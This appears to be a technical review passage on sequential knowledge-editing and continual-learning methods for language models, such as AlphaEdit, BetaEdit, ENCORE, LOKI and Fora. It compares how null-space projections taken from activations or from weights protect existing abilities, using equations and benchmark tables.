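Gemma-2's edits did reduce its accuracy on unrelated ZsRE questions, from 12.39% to 0.50%. Normalisation may have contributed indirectly, because an edit that misses its target leaves a large gap for the next layer to close, and larger edits leak more. The choice of layers is another possible cause. For the new models, the team followed general practice and chose layers at roughly 15 to 30% of the network's depth. No experiment in the study separates these causes.

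### The runs to 10,000 edits

Ananth K S and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 CounterFact edits on four models:

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| GPT-J | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |

They conclude that protection breaks down at around 5,000 edits, possibly because the null space has filled up. But the scores at 5,000 edits are odd, because all four models are within two points of the 50% expected from random ranking and two of them then recover.

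GPT-J's recovery is especially hard to explain as a real change in the model, because later edits to other facts would have had to restore earlier edits that had failed. The standard errors in the study imply that each score covers all the edits so far. To score 97.83% over 10,000 edits, GPT-J must have passed on more than 95% of the first 5,000, even if every later edit succeeded. After those first 5,000 edits, it had passed on only 48% of them.

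Other measurements also conflict with a collapse at 5,000 edits. GPT-J scored 0.77 on classifying film reviews after 5,000 edits, compared with 0.75 before editing, and Llama 3 still scored 0.86. In their BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues found 95.9% efficacy for GPT-J after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, on a stricter test. An evaluation error or a faulty run at 5,000 edits therefore seems more likely than damage that later reversed. Ananth K S and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an artefact.

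An independent experiment supports the reproduction's figure for Llama 3 at 10,000 edits. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) also used batches of 100 and measured 72.67% efficacy and 52.90% specificity, close to the reproduction's 69.35% and 52.86%, so the decline on Llama 3 is well established. The size of the decline on GPT-2 XL is still uncertain because the two experiments disagree widely on efficacy, with 88.58% in the 2025 paper and 48.48% in the reproduction.

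AlphaEdit's projector stays fixed, while the penalty for disturbing earlier edits grows with each batch. This also fits poorly with the idea that the null space fills up.

### General ability and refusals

The study tracked general ability after every 1,000 edits. It reported F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and take account of both false positives and missed cases. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

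| Test | Before editing | 3,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 6,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MMLU | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| BoolQ | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first three rows confirm that AlphaEdit preserves most of Llama 3's ability up to about 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues reported. They also show a loss after that, which is sharpest between 5,000 and 6,000 edits.

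On XSTest, the model lost its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The score does not show whether it refused too often or too rarely. If F1 is averaged over two equally common classes, a model scores 0.33 whether it always refuses or never does. The evidence on refusals comes almost entirely from Llama 3 8B, since the other three models started at only 0.39 to 0.42.

Llama 3.2 3B deteriorated much earlier. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after the first 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000, when its efficacy on CounterFact was still 97.45%. A severely damaged model can therefore still have high editing scores, so a developer has to test general ability separately.

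### Measuring leakage

Liu and colleagues attribute the long-run damage to the null space being only approximate. As evidence that K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank, they cite *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reports about 44 million keys per layer in MEMIT's preparation step. The keys have 6,400 dimensions in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, and K₀K₀ᵀ has full rank once K₀ includes as many independent keys as dimensions.

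MEMIT's formula inverts the matrix, so the matrix must have full rank, whereas AlphaEdit needs it to be rank-deficient. A developer can't just sample less text to get an exact null space, because Gupta and colleagues found that editing performance suffered when they used only about as many keys as dimensions. About twice as many keys as dimensions was enough for GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and they recommend ten times as many to be safe.

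To measure the consequences, Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as

‖(W + D)K₀ − V₀‖,

where D is the sum of all the edits so far and V₀ = WK₀ holds the original outputs. The expression reduces to ‖DK₀‖, so it is the square root of the total squared leakage on the preserved keys.

In a test on Llama 3 with 2,000 CounterFact edits inserted one at a time, AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero, kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. This was true with and without AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

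AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT, even though it uses a projector, because it drops the preservation term from its objective. Within the free directions, it therefore doesn't penalize changes more heavily where there is more energy. Suppose a direction has an average energy of 0.01, which is below the cutoff of 0.02 that Liu and colleagues use. On Llama 3, MEMIT multiplies this average by 15,000, which gives the direction a penalty of 150. In AlphaEdit, only the ridge weight of 10 limits the edit there. For a new key of length 1 along that direction, MEMIT makes 1/151 of the wanted change and AlphaEdit makes 1/11, so AlphaEdit leaks about 14 times as much. AlphaEdit leaks less in the strong directions, but the leakage from thousands of edits in the weak ones can outweigh that reduction.

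The measure counts only the preserved keys in the calibration set, so it leaves out additional damage to inputs that the set does not represent.

### Why remembering earlier edits helps

AlphaEdit's penalty on changes to earlier edits protects those facts, as intended, and Liu and colleagues noticed that it also protects general ability. After 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 with a penalty of this kind, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8%, compared with zero and 10.0% without it.

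Their explanation concerns the size of the total weight change. For a single new key kₜ and wanted change rₜ, MEMIT with a history term makes the edit

Dₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜ₋₁kₜ₋₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

Without the history term, the products of earlier keys are missing from the bracket. The squared size of the total change after T edits is

‖D₁ + … + D_T‖² = Σ‖Dₜ‖² + 2Σ⟨Dₛ, Dₜ⟩,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of edits and ⟨Dₛ, Dₜ⟩ adds up the products of their matching entries. Edits that point in similar directions make the second sum large. The history term makes the bracket larger along directions that earlier edits have used, so the inverse shrinks the new edit there. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any number of edits above one, the total change is then smaller than it would be without the term.

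An extreme example makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose that every new key is the same unit vector, that the preserved keys contribute a penalty of 1 along it, and that each edit asks for another change of r in the layer's output. Without a history term, each edit supplies r/2. With it, the first edit supplies r/2, the second r/3, the third r/4 and so on. The last column of the table shows a joint calculation that fits all the facts together and measures each wanted change from the original weights:

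| Number of edits | Total change, no history term | Total change, with history term | Total change, joint calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5r | 0.5r | 0.5r |
| 100 | 50r | 4.2r | 0.99r |
| 10,000 | 5,000r | 8.8r | 1.00r |

The theorem assumes that edits do not conflict, meaning that ⟨Dₛ, Dₜ⟩ is never negative. If the change requested in the example's second edit were −r, the two edits would cancel without a history term, because r/2 − r/2 = 0. With the term, they would add up to r/2 − r/3 = r/6, so the history term would increase the total change.

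The theorem also bounds only the size of the edit, not the leakage or the loss of ability. The link to general ability comes from experiments in which models broke down as the total weight change grew large. Liu and colleagues tried other ways of keeping the change small, such as doubling MEMIT's preservation penalty or adding the keys of randomly chosen facts instead of those edited earlier. These reduced the total change somewhat but made editing less successful. The benefit therefore depends on including the keys of earlier edits, not just on a stronger penalty.

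*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up with some of the same authors, proved upper limits on the size of the weights that follow the same pattern as the table. Without a history term, the size grows at most in proportion to the number of edits. With a history term, it grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of that number, and if each step reproduces the joint calculation, it grows by no more than a constant. These limits assume that keys and wanted changes stay below a fixed size. That assumption can fail as a model approaches collapse, which is why the weights in some runs grew much faster.

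The follow-up also shows how to reproduce the joint calculation one fact at a time. The program computes each target output v from a saved copy of the original model, and the edit is

D = (v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where W holds the current weights and A is the full bracket in the formula above, including the new key. The factor v − Wk leaves out whatever earlier edits have already contributed.

Qwen3-8B, edited this way with MEMIT's objective, still gave the new object as its top prediction for 91.3% of 10,000 CounterFact facts. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5%. The exact equivalence holds only when a developer edits a single layer or treats each layer independently, because otherwise editing one layer changes the keys that enter the next.

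Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit fails after about 2,000 single edits to Llama 3, whereas editing 10,000 facts jointly still works. This is another reason to doubt that AlphaEdit runs out of free directions, because the larger number of facts can fit and the failure comes from adding them in many separate steps.

### BetaEdit's repair

BetaEdit, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, makes two changes to AlphaEdit. First, it restores the preservation term that AlphaEdit dropped. For a first batch of facts it minimises

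‖DPK₁ − R‖² + λ₁‖DPK₀‖²,

plus a penalty on the size of the edit. The projector still blocks the strong directions completely, while the restored term discourages edits in the free directions according to how much energy they have.

Second, BetaEdit recomputes the projector as edits accumulate. The full procedure in each layer is:

1. Compute C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ and build the projector P from its eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.02.
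2. For each new batch, with keys K and wanted changes R, add the edit D = RKᵀP(λ₂I + (KKᵀ + C)P)⁻¹, with λ₂ = 10.
3. Add KKᵀ to C, so that later edits also avoid disturbing this batch.
4. After every 1,000 edits, recompute P from the current C.

Between two refreshes, BetaEdit only penalises changes to recently edited facts. At the next refresh, it adds the strong directions of those facts to the protected subspace, much as Gradient Projection Memory adds a finished task's directions. Refreshing after every edit would give stronger protection but require a compute-intensive decomposition each time.

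*EvoEdit* (2025) similarly keeps the projector aligned with earlier edits. It reports that in AlphaEdit, the part of the earlier keys that lies in the free directions grows as edits accumulate. It then becomes increasingly hard to fit new facts without disturbing earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues tested BetaEdit with single edits, which is harder than using batches of 100 because the same number of facts requires 100 times as many updates. They also used a stricter definition of efficacy, in which the new object must be the model's top prediction. On this test a broken model scores zero, not 50%. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both had a history term. Efficacy on CounterFact was:

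| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |

BetaEdit was the only one of the three methods that still worked on all three models after 10,000 edits. Its efficacy on ZsRE was above 92% on every model, and the edited Llama 3 still scored between 57 and 59% on MMLU. But it did not protect neighbouring facts. On CounterFact, the share of unrelated prompts that Llama 3 answered correctly fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%, and Qwen3's share fell from 14.0% to 3.8%.

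In the original experiments, AlphaEdit was far ahead of MEMIT on Llama 3. But when both methods had a history term and edits were made one at a time, MEMIT, which uses a soft penalty and no projector, lasted longer on two of the three models than AlphaEdit, which uses a hard cutoff.

On Llama 3 and Qwen3, removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced CounterFact efficacy to zero after 5,000 edits. On GPT-J, removing either one lowered efficacy by only four or five points after 10,000 edits, consistent with the other evidence that GPT-J tolerates editing unusually well. The refreshed projector also helped MEMIT and two related methods, all of which remained effective through 10,000 edits when Liu and colleagues added it.

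BetaEdit's results also depend on λ₁, the strength of the restored penalty. With λ₁ at 0 or 10, Llama 3 collapsed within 5,000 edits. With λ₁ at 10,000, specificity was high but the penalty prevented many edits from taking effect. BetaEdit therefore brings back some of the trade-off between preserving old facts and adding new ones that AlphaEdit was meant to remove.

### Growing weights

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues trace the damage to growth in the Frobenius norm (overall size) of the edited matrices. The norm rose with every update. Over 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, it doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady increase from fine-tuning only one part of a model, so the formulas of fact editing are not the only cause. *Norm Anchors Make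 Model Edits Last* (2026) derives an exponential increase in the squared norm for a simplified version of ROME, and its experiments fit this prediction.

Larger weights produce larger outputs, and a transformer adds up the outputs of all its blocks. In the unedited Llama 3, layer 8's feed-forward block accounted for about 1% of the summed sizes of these outputs. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edits succeed partly by reducing the relative contribution of the rest of the network, which other tasks need.

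This mechanism depends on more than the protected keys. An edit may barely change a layer's outputs on the calibration set yet make them very large on other inputs.

A second cause is the target value itself, because the gradient descent that finds it tends to go too far. Llama 3 gave facts that it had learned in training an average probability of 49%, but it gave facts inserted with AlphaEdit 75%. Gupta and colleagues instead stop the search as soon as the new object is the most likely next word in all the contexts used. Their own method, ENCORE, adds this early stopping and a penalty on weight changes to MEMIT, and it uses no projector. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the results were:

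| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.68% | 49.29% | 51.31% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.67% | 63.44% | 52.90% |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.43% | 82.08% | 56.50% |
| ENCORE | 88.77% | 78.19% | 60.07% |

Early stopping alone raised AlphaEdit's efficacy by almost 16 points without changing the projector. A large part of AlphaEdit's long-run failure on Llama 3 therefore came from excessive targets rather than the choice of directions. ENCORE matched AlphaEdit with early stopping by limiting each edit, without using a null space. Gupta and colleagues report that ENCORE kept general ability at the level of the unedited model throughout.

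### Conflicting facts

Almost every edit in CounterFact and ZsRE has a different subject, which fits the assumption that edits do not conflict. Real corrections may concern the same person or place several times. Editing at the end of the subject's name then produces very similar keys that need different outputs.

Liu and colleagues created a severe version of this problem by editing at the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". After only 300 edits to Llama 3, efficacy was 54.7% even with a history term, compared with 96.8% when they edited at the subject. By 2,000 edits, the model no longer worked. They list repeated subjects and long prompts with several subjects as limitations of BetaEdit.

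Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, address conflicts directly. They argue that AlphaEdit struggles both when a new fact conflicts with protected knowledge and when it conflicts with an earlier edit. If a new key lies mostly in the protected subspace, the projector removes most of the edit that the fact needs. AlphaEdit+ responds in three ways:

- It relaxes the null-space constraint by adding a small matrix, which it finds by optimisation, so that an edit can use some protected directions when necessary.
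- It gives earlier edits different weights in the history term, so that an outdated fact need not resist its own correction as strongly as the others do.
- It smooths the target values when the facts to insert are highly inconsistent with one another.

The team reports better results than AlphaEdit on both the standard datasets and datasets built to contain such conflicts. Relaxing the constraint removes the guarantee along the directions the edit reopens.

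### Whose activations the projector protects

All the methods so far take the preserved keys from Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this choice leaves mathematics and programming poorly protected. Encyclopedia articles rarely activate the directions used for those skills, so an editing method allows changes along them.

They first tested this with MEMIT on OLMo-2, a model whose training data is public. After 2,000 edits with Wikipedia keys, the model solved 35.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and scored 14.0% on a programming test. When they instead sampled keys from the model's pretraining mixture, the scores rose to 48.5% and 23.8%. The edits became slightly less successful, as expected when protecting more directions.

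Most models' training data is unavailable, and later training stages shift the activations anyway. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the model write its own calibration text. They start each passage with a single random token, let the model continue, and collect the keys. Starting with the usual beginning-of-text marker worked less well because the model produced repetitive assistant-style replies. Preparing a model takes about two hours.

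The difference was largest for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B. After 20,000 edits in batch mode, the model solved 10.9% of the GSM8K problems when the keys came from Wikipedia and 79.9% when they came from the model's own text. Kwon and colleagues kept the editing formula and the rule for choosing protected directions the same, so nearly all of this loss came from what the calibration set left out. Restoring the leakage penalty or refreshing the projector cannot correct that omission if both rely on the same Wikipedia sample.

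## Taking the protected directions from weights or from activations

Almost every projector described so far is computed from activations, so it protects only what the sampled examples cover. Several recent methods instead take the protected directions from the model's weights, which requires no examples. Other methods still use activations but collect them on examples of the ability a developer wants to keep.

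### Strong weights and strong activations

The singular value decomposition works on a weight matrix just as it does on activations:

W = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The layer multiplies an activation's component along the input direction bᵢ by the singular value sᵢ and adds the result to its output along aᵢ. Weight-based methods protect the directions with the largest sᵢ, while activation-based methods protect those along which the protected activations have the most energy.

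Directions taken from the weights can differ from those taken from activations. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its first output is ten times its first input, and its second output equals its second input, so its strongest input direction is (1, 0). Every protected activation is a multiple of (0, 1), such as (0, 3), and the new task uses the activation (2, 0). The proposed edit adds 1 to each of the four weights.

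| Protection | Rows of the remaining edit | Change on protected (0, 3) | Change on new (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| Strongest weight direction, input side only | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Strongest weight direction, input and output sides | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Activation direction | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

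Protecting the strongest weight direction on the input side blocks the new task and prevents none of the damage. Also protecting the output side keeps the first output unchanged, but the second still doubles from 3 to 6. Protecting the activation direction gives the wanted result on both inputs. If the protected activation had been (3, 0), the two approaches would have given the same direction.

The condition Dx = 0 does not involve W, so the weights are useful for finding the protected directions only if they reflect the activations. We have some reason to expect that they do, because gradient descent builds W from steps of the form δxᵀ.

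### LOKI: editing in the null space of the weights

Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, develop this idea for fact editing. AlphaEdit restricts edits to directions in which stored keys are weak. LOKI restricts them to directions that the layer currently ignores, meaning vectors v with Wv = 0. It makes each edit in three steps:

1. Choose a few layers for the new fact, three in the main experiment. LOKI prefers layers whose activations depend strongly on the model's final output and weakly on its input.
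2. Decompose the second feed-forward matrix in each chosen layer, and build a projector from the input directions whose singular value is zero.
3. Train these matrices on the new fact by gradient descent, projecting each gradient and limiting the size of the edit.

The second feed-forward matrix typically has four times as many inputs as outputs, so at least three quarters of its input directions have a singular value of zero. Eskandar and colleagues found that using only 1,000 to 3,000 of these directions reduced interference. The weights provide no basis for choosing which ones to use, because their singular values are all equal.

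LOKI's theorem relates this space to the null space of the activations. Let the columns of X be the activations that entered the layer during training. If a direction v is orthogonal to all of them, then Wv = 0. The proof writes the trained weights as

W = W₀ + EXᵀ,

where W₀ holds the initial weights and the columns of E are the error vectors multiplied by the learning rates. If Xᵀv = 0, the second term contributes nothing to Wv. The first contributes nothing if the initial weights were close to zero, which the proof assumes. Applying the result to a finished model also requires its activations to be nearly the same as they were during training. Eskandar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Language models are also usually trained with Adam or a relative of it, whose rescaling breaks the form δxᵀ.

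Even with these assumptions, the theorem does not guarantee protection. It shows that every direction orthogonal to the training activations lies in the null space of the weights, but protection requires every direction in that null space to be orthogonal to the activations. Suppose a layer with one output starts from zero and trains on the activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) with equal error signals. The two steps add up to a multiple of (6, 0), so (0, 1) lies in the null space of the weights. An edit of (0, 1) would pass through LOKI's projector, yet it would change the outputs on the two training activations by 4 and −4. If the training activations span the whole space, as they usually do in practice, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so the theorem gives no information.

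The two spaces overlap in real models. Eskandar and colleagues measured the distance between LOKI's null space and AlphaEdit's approximate one in layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3. It ranged from 2.40 to 3.19, compared with 3.69 to 5.01 for random subspaces of the same size. The weights therefore carry some information about the activations but are far from a perfect substitute for them.

The main experiment applied 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, one at a time. The preservation score was the share of unrelated questions that the model answered as it had before editing. Eskandar and colleagues also gave AlphaEdit LOKI's layer choice and ran LOKI on AlphaEdit's layers:

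| Method | Layers edited | New facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated answers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4 to 8 | 76% | 88% | 65% | 76% |
| LOKI | 4 to 8 | 81% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| AlphaEdit | Chosen for each fact | 94% | 80% | 78% | 84% |
| LOKI | Chosen for each fact | 91% | 87% | 88% | 89% |

On the same fixed layers, LOKI and AlphaEdit had almost the same average, so most of LOKI's 13-point lead in the original comparison depends on choosing layers separately for each fact. LOKI kept more unrelated answers with either choice of layers, and removing its projection cut the share it kept from 88% to 49%. This is good evidence that the weight null space offers protection, but weaker evidence that weights are a better source of protected directions than activations, because the two methods also compute their edits differently, LOKI by gradient descent and AlphaEdit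 with a formula.

Results on other tests were mixed. After 600 corrections to biographies, Llama 3 kept 85% of unrelated outputs with LOKI and 5% with AlphaEdit. After 75 edits about new entities, GPT-J kept 81% with LOKI and 97% with AlphaEdit.

LOKI also saves preparation time. Collecting AlphaEdit's statistics for all 32 layers of Llama 3 would take about 25 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor, but AlphaEdit edits only five of those layers. When Eskandar and colleagues spread the preparation time for five layers over 600 edits, AlphaEdit took about twice as long per edit as LOKI.

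### Subspace Tuning: protecting 99% of the weight directions

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) use weight directions to protect a language model's general abilities during fine-tuning. Their method, Subspace Tuning, protects the strongest 99% of each matrix's singular directions, by count. This leaves a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with only 41 free input directions and 41 free output directions.

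Any edit splits into four blocks, according to the input directions it responds to and the output directions it affects:

- protected input to protected output
- free input to protected output
- protected input to free output
- free input to free output

Subspace Tuning keeps only the last block of the edit. In the two-dimensional example, where each block is a single weight, this would be the weight from the second input to the second output. Removing the two blocks with protected inputs is enough to keep the layer's response to those inputs unchanged. Also removing the free-to-protected block preserves the matrix's largest singular values and their directions exactly.

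The program projects the step that the optimiser produces, as Adam-NSCL does. Chavan and colleagues tested this choice by training a small Qwen model for 60 steps on eight short completions, such as the capital of France. They measured how much of the weight change entered protected directions, and how much the model's loss rose on four unrelated sentences:

| What the program projects | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
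|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and total change | 0% | 3.28 |
| Optimiser's step | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting both the gradient and the total change keeps the edit in the free directions, but it makes the steps the wrong size because Adam computes step sizes from past gradients, which in this scheme have all been projected.

In the main experiments, Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. General ability was the average score on five tests of science, broad knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They compared Subspace Tuning with two other weight-based methods. Sculpting removes only the protected-to-protected block, and does so from the gradient. OPLoRA trains a pair of small matrices between two fixed projectors and normally protects only 16 to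 128 directions. Averaged over the four subjects, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy on the new subject | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 71.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | 37.6% |
| Sculpting | 77.9% | 54.9% |
| OPLoRA, original settings | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| OPLoRA, protecting 99% of directions | 74.8% | 73.1% |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7% | 79.6% |
| Subspace Tuning, refreshed every 10 steps | 79.5% | 74.9% |

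Subspace Tuning matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new subjects and lost only 1.4 points of general ability. The refreshed version recomputes the protected directions from the current weights during training. This opens new directions for learning but weakens the protection of the original model.

Larger models lost less general ability with Subspace Tuning. After five passes over the science data, a model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 8.0 points, while models with 8 and 14 billion each lost 0.9. With ordinary fine-tuning, models of all sizes lost between 30 and 38 points.

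The advantage was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning. Learning science lowered its general score from 68.5% to 62.8% under Subspace Tuning and to 63.0% under ordinary fine-tuning. In this case 99% protection left too little room to learn the task, so Chavan and colleagues reduced it to 90%. They used the same learning rate for ordinary and constrained training in the main experiments, so part of the large gap on Qwen3 may arise because that rate suits Subspace Tuning better.

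These experiments show that a very tight restriction can preserve general ability without preventing learning, but none of the comparisons uses an equally small set of random directions, so we can't conclude that the weakest weight directions are the best place to learn.

### Other weight-based methods

NuSA-CL, the method in *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models*, also restricts both sides of an edit to weak weight directions. It trains a small matrix between them, merges the result into the weights, and decomposes the new weights before the next task. After training on a sequence of 11 image datasets with NuSA-CL, the image–text model CLIP had an average accuracy of 82.8%. InfLoRA, which stores a small memory of past gradient directions, reached 83.6%, and unprotected training of small add-on matrices reached 79.9%. On datasets the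 model had not yet trained on, NuSA-CL reached 68.6% and InfLoRA 66.2%. NuSA-CL's theoretical bound limits the overlap between the edit and the old weights, but not the change in the model's outputs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, apply the same two-sided filter to fact editing. They first rebuilt Llama 3's feed-forward matrices from only their strongest components. Those that made up 5% of the sum of singular values preserved about 63% of the model's score on language tests. Random changes of a fixed size also did far more damage along strong weight directions than along weak ones. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the strongest directions had rotated nearly at right angles to the originals.

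The REVIVE filter removes any part of an edit that involves a strong input or output direction. MEMIT with this filter still reached 83.45% efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. The damage experiment is the most direct evidence that strong weight directions matter, but activations could also explain the result. If activations from ordinary text have more energy along those directions, a change there causes more leakage whatever the size of the weights.

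### Fora: collecting directions from the ability to keep

A weight matrix combines everything a model has learned. *Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) argues that its largest directions show where the weights are large, not where a particular ability is active. Translation, for example, might depend on many directions of moderate weight.

To protect such an ability, Fora runs 500 to 1,000 examples of it through the model. The examples need no correct answers. In each layer, Fora takes the 16 directions with the most activation energy as the columns of a matrix Q, and the edit becomes

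D = P_out M (I − QQᵀ) + R.

M is a full matrix that training can adjust freely. P_out removes the 100 strongest output directions of the original weights, so Fora takes its protected directions from activations on the input side and from weights on the output side. R rescales each of the original matrix's weaker singular values by a separate number.

For an activation in the span of Q, the first term is zero but R may not be, so the full method can still affect protected activations. When Zhou and Xie trained R alone on a set of arithmetic word problems, the model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 49.7% to 23.7%. But R had almost no effect on the protected ability when used alongside M, and leaving it out restores the exact guarantee with little downside.

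Zhou and Xie tested Fora on Qwen3-1.7B. They first strengthened either translation or mathematics, then trained the model on 1,000 examples of something else. COGS, one of the new tasks, asks the model to convert sentences into formal statements of their meaning. For translation they measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The key experiment omitted R and changed only the source of the protected input directions:

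| New task | Measure of the protected ability | Before | No protection | Weight directions | Activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Translation perplexity | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| School mathematics | Translation perplexity | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Translation | GSM8K accuracy | 49.7% | 47.4% | 47.1% | 48.8% |

Protecting directions taken from the weights worked no better than no protection, even though there were 100 of them and only 16 taken from activations. The activation directions gave the better result in all five runs of both the COGS and translation experiments. Protecting them reduced performance on the new tasks only slightly. Accuracy on COGS was 98.6%, compared with 99.0% without protection.

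Activation directions also did better than weight directions when Zhou and Xie trained small add-on matrices on COGS instead of the full weights. Translation perplexity was 4.38 with Fora's projectors. With OPLoRA it was 4.54, the same as without protection. CorDA also reached 4.38, although it uses activation statistics only to choose a starting point for training. The evidence therefore favours using activations, but not necessarily enforcing the constraint throughout training.

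It is less certain whether these directions are specific to one ability. Protecting 4 directions kept GSM8K accuracy within half a point of protecting 64. The few strongest directions may be common to most text, in which case examples of translation might protect mathematics almost as well as examples of mathematics do. Zhou and Xie did not test this, and they have not yet run their planned comparison with random directions. All the experiments used one small model.

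### SPACE-LoRA: deciding how many directions to keep

Fora protects the same number of directions in every layer, while Yoo and colleagues let the number vary by layer. SPACE-LoRA ranks each layer's directions by the energy of all past activations, then uses Fisher information to decide how many to protect. Fisher information measures how sensitive the old tasks' loss is to changes in the weights.

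For each old example, the program computes the gradient G of the loss with respect to the layer's weights. The sensitivity of direction uⱼ is the average of ‖Guⱼ‖². For a single activation x with error vector δ, the gradient is δxᵀ, and so

‖Guⱼ‖² = ‖δ‖²(xᵀuⱼ)².

This is the activation's energy along uⱼ, multiplied by the squared size of the error signal at the layer's output. An activation therefore contributes more if the old task's loss depends strongly on the layer's output for it. SPACE-LoRA protects the fewest leading directions that together account for a chosen share of the total sensitivity, usually 90%.

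Suppose three directions hold 95%, 4% and 1% of the energy, but 60%, 35% and 5% of the sensitivity. An energy rule with a 90% threshold would protect only the first direction, while SPACE-LoRA would protect the first two. SPACE-LoRA keeps the directions in order of energy, so to protect a sensitive direction with little energy, it must also protect every direction with more energy.

Yoo and colleagues compared the Fisher rule with protecting the same number of directions in every layer. The Fisher rule raised final accuracy by 2.12 points on five groups of image classes and 1.34 points on ten language tasks. Forgetting was slightly worse in both tests, so the gain came from leaving more room for new tasks where the old ones needed less protection.

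SPACE-LoRA did best against other continual-learning methods when the tasks were varied. It scored 86.26% on nine separate image datasets, compared with 80.88% for InfLoRA, and 69.79% on 15 language tasks, compared with 67.54%. But when the image classes came in 20 small groups, it scored 69.65% and InfLoRA scored 72.23%. Its accuracy can also depend heavily on the threshold, and fell from 86.26% to 80.41% on the nine image datasets when the threshold was raised from 90% to 95%.

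### Choosing a source

The strongest argument for using weights is that a developer who downloads a model seldom has its training data, and may want to preserve abilities that nobody has listed. Chavan and colleagues argue that nobody can reconstruct a representative sample of a large language model's training text. Weight-based protection doesn't need such a sample, so it cannot miss an ability merely because someone left it out of a calibration set.

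Two results on fact editing weaken this argument. A modest sample of keys was enough for MEMIT, and the models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments generated useful calibration text themselves.

Activations are the better choice when a developer can name the behaviour to keep and has examples of it. The condition Dx = 0 depends directly on activations, and using them can leave more of the layer free to change. Fora needed only 16 directions per layer, whereas Subspace Tuning protects nearly all of them. But protection suffers when the examples are unrepresentative, as when keys from Wikipedia failed to protect mathematics. SPACE-LoRA also needs correct answers for the old examples, because it computes their loss.

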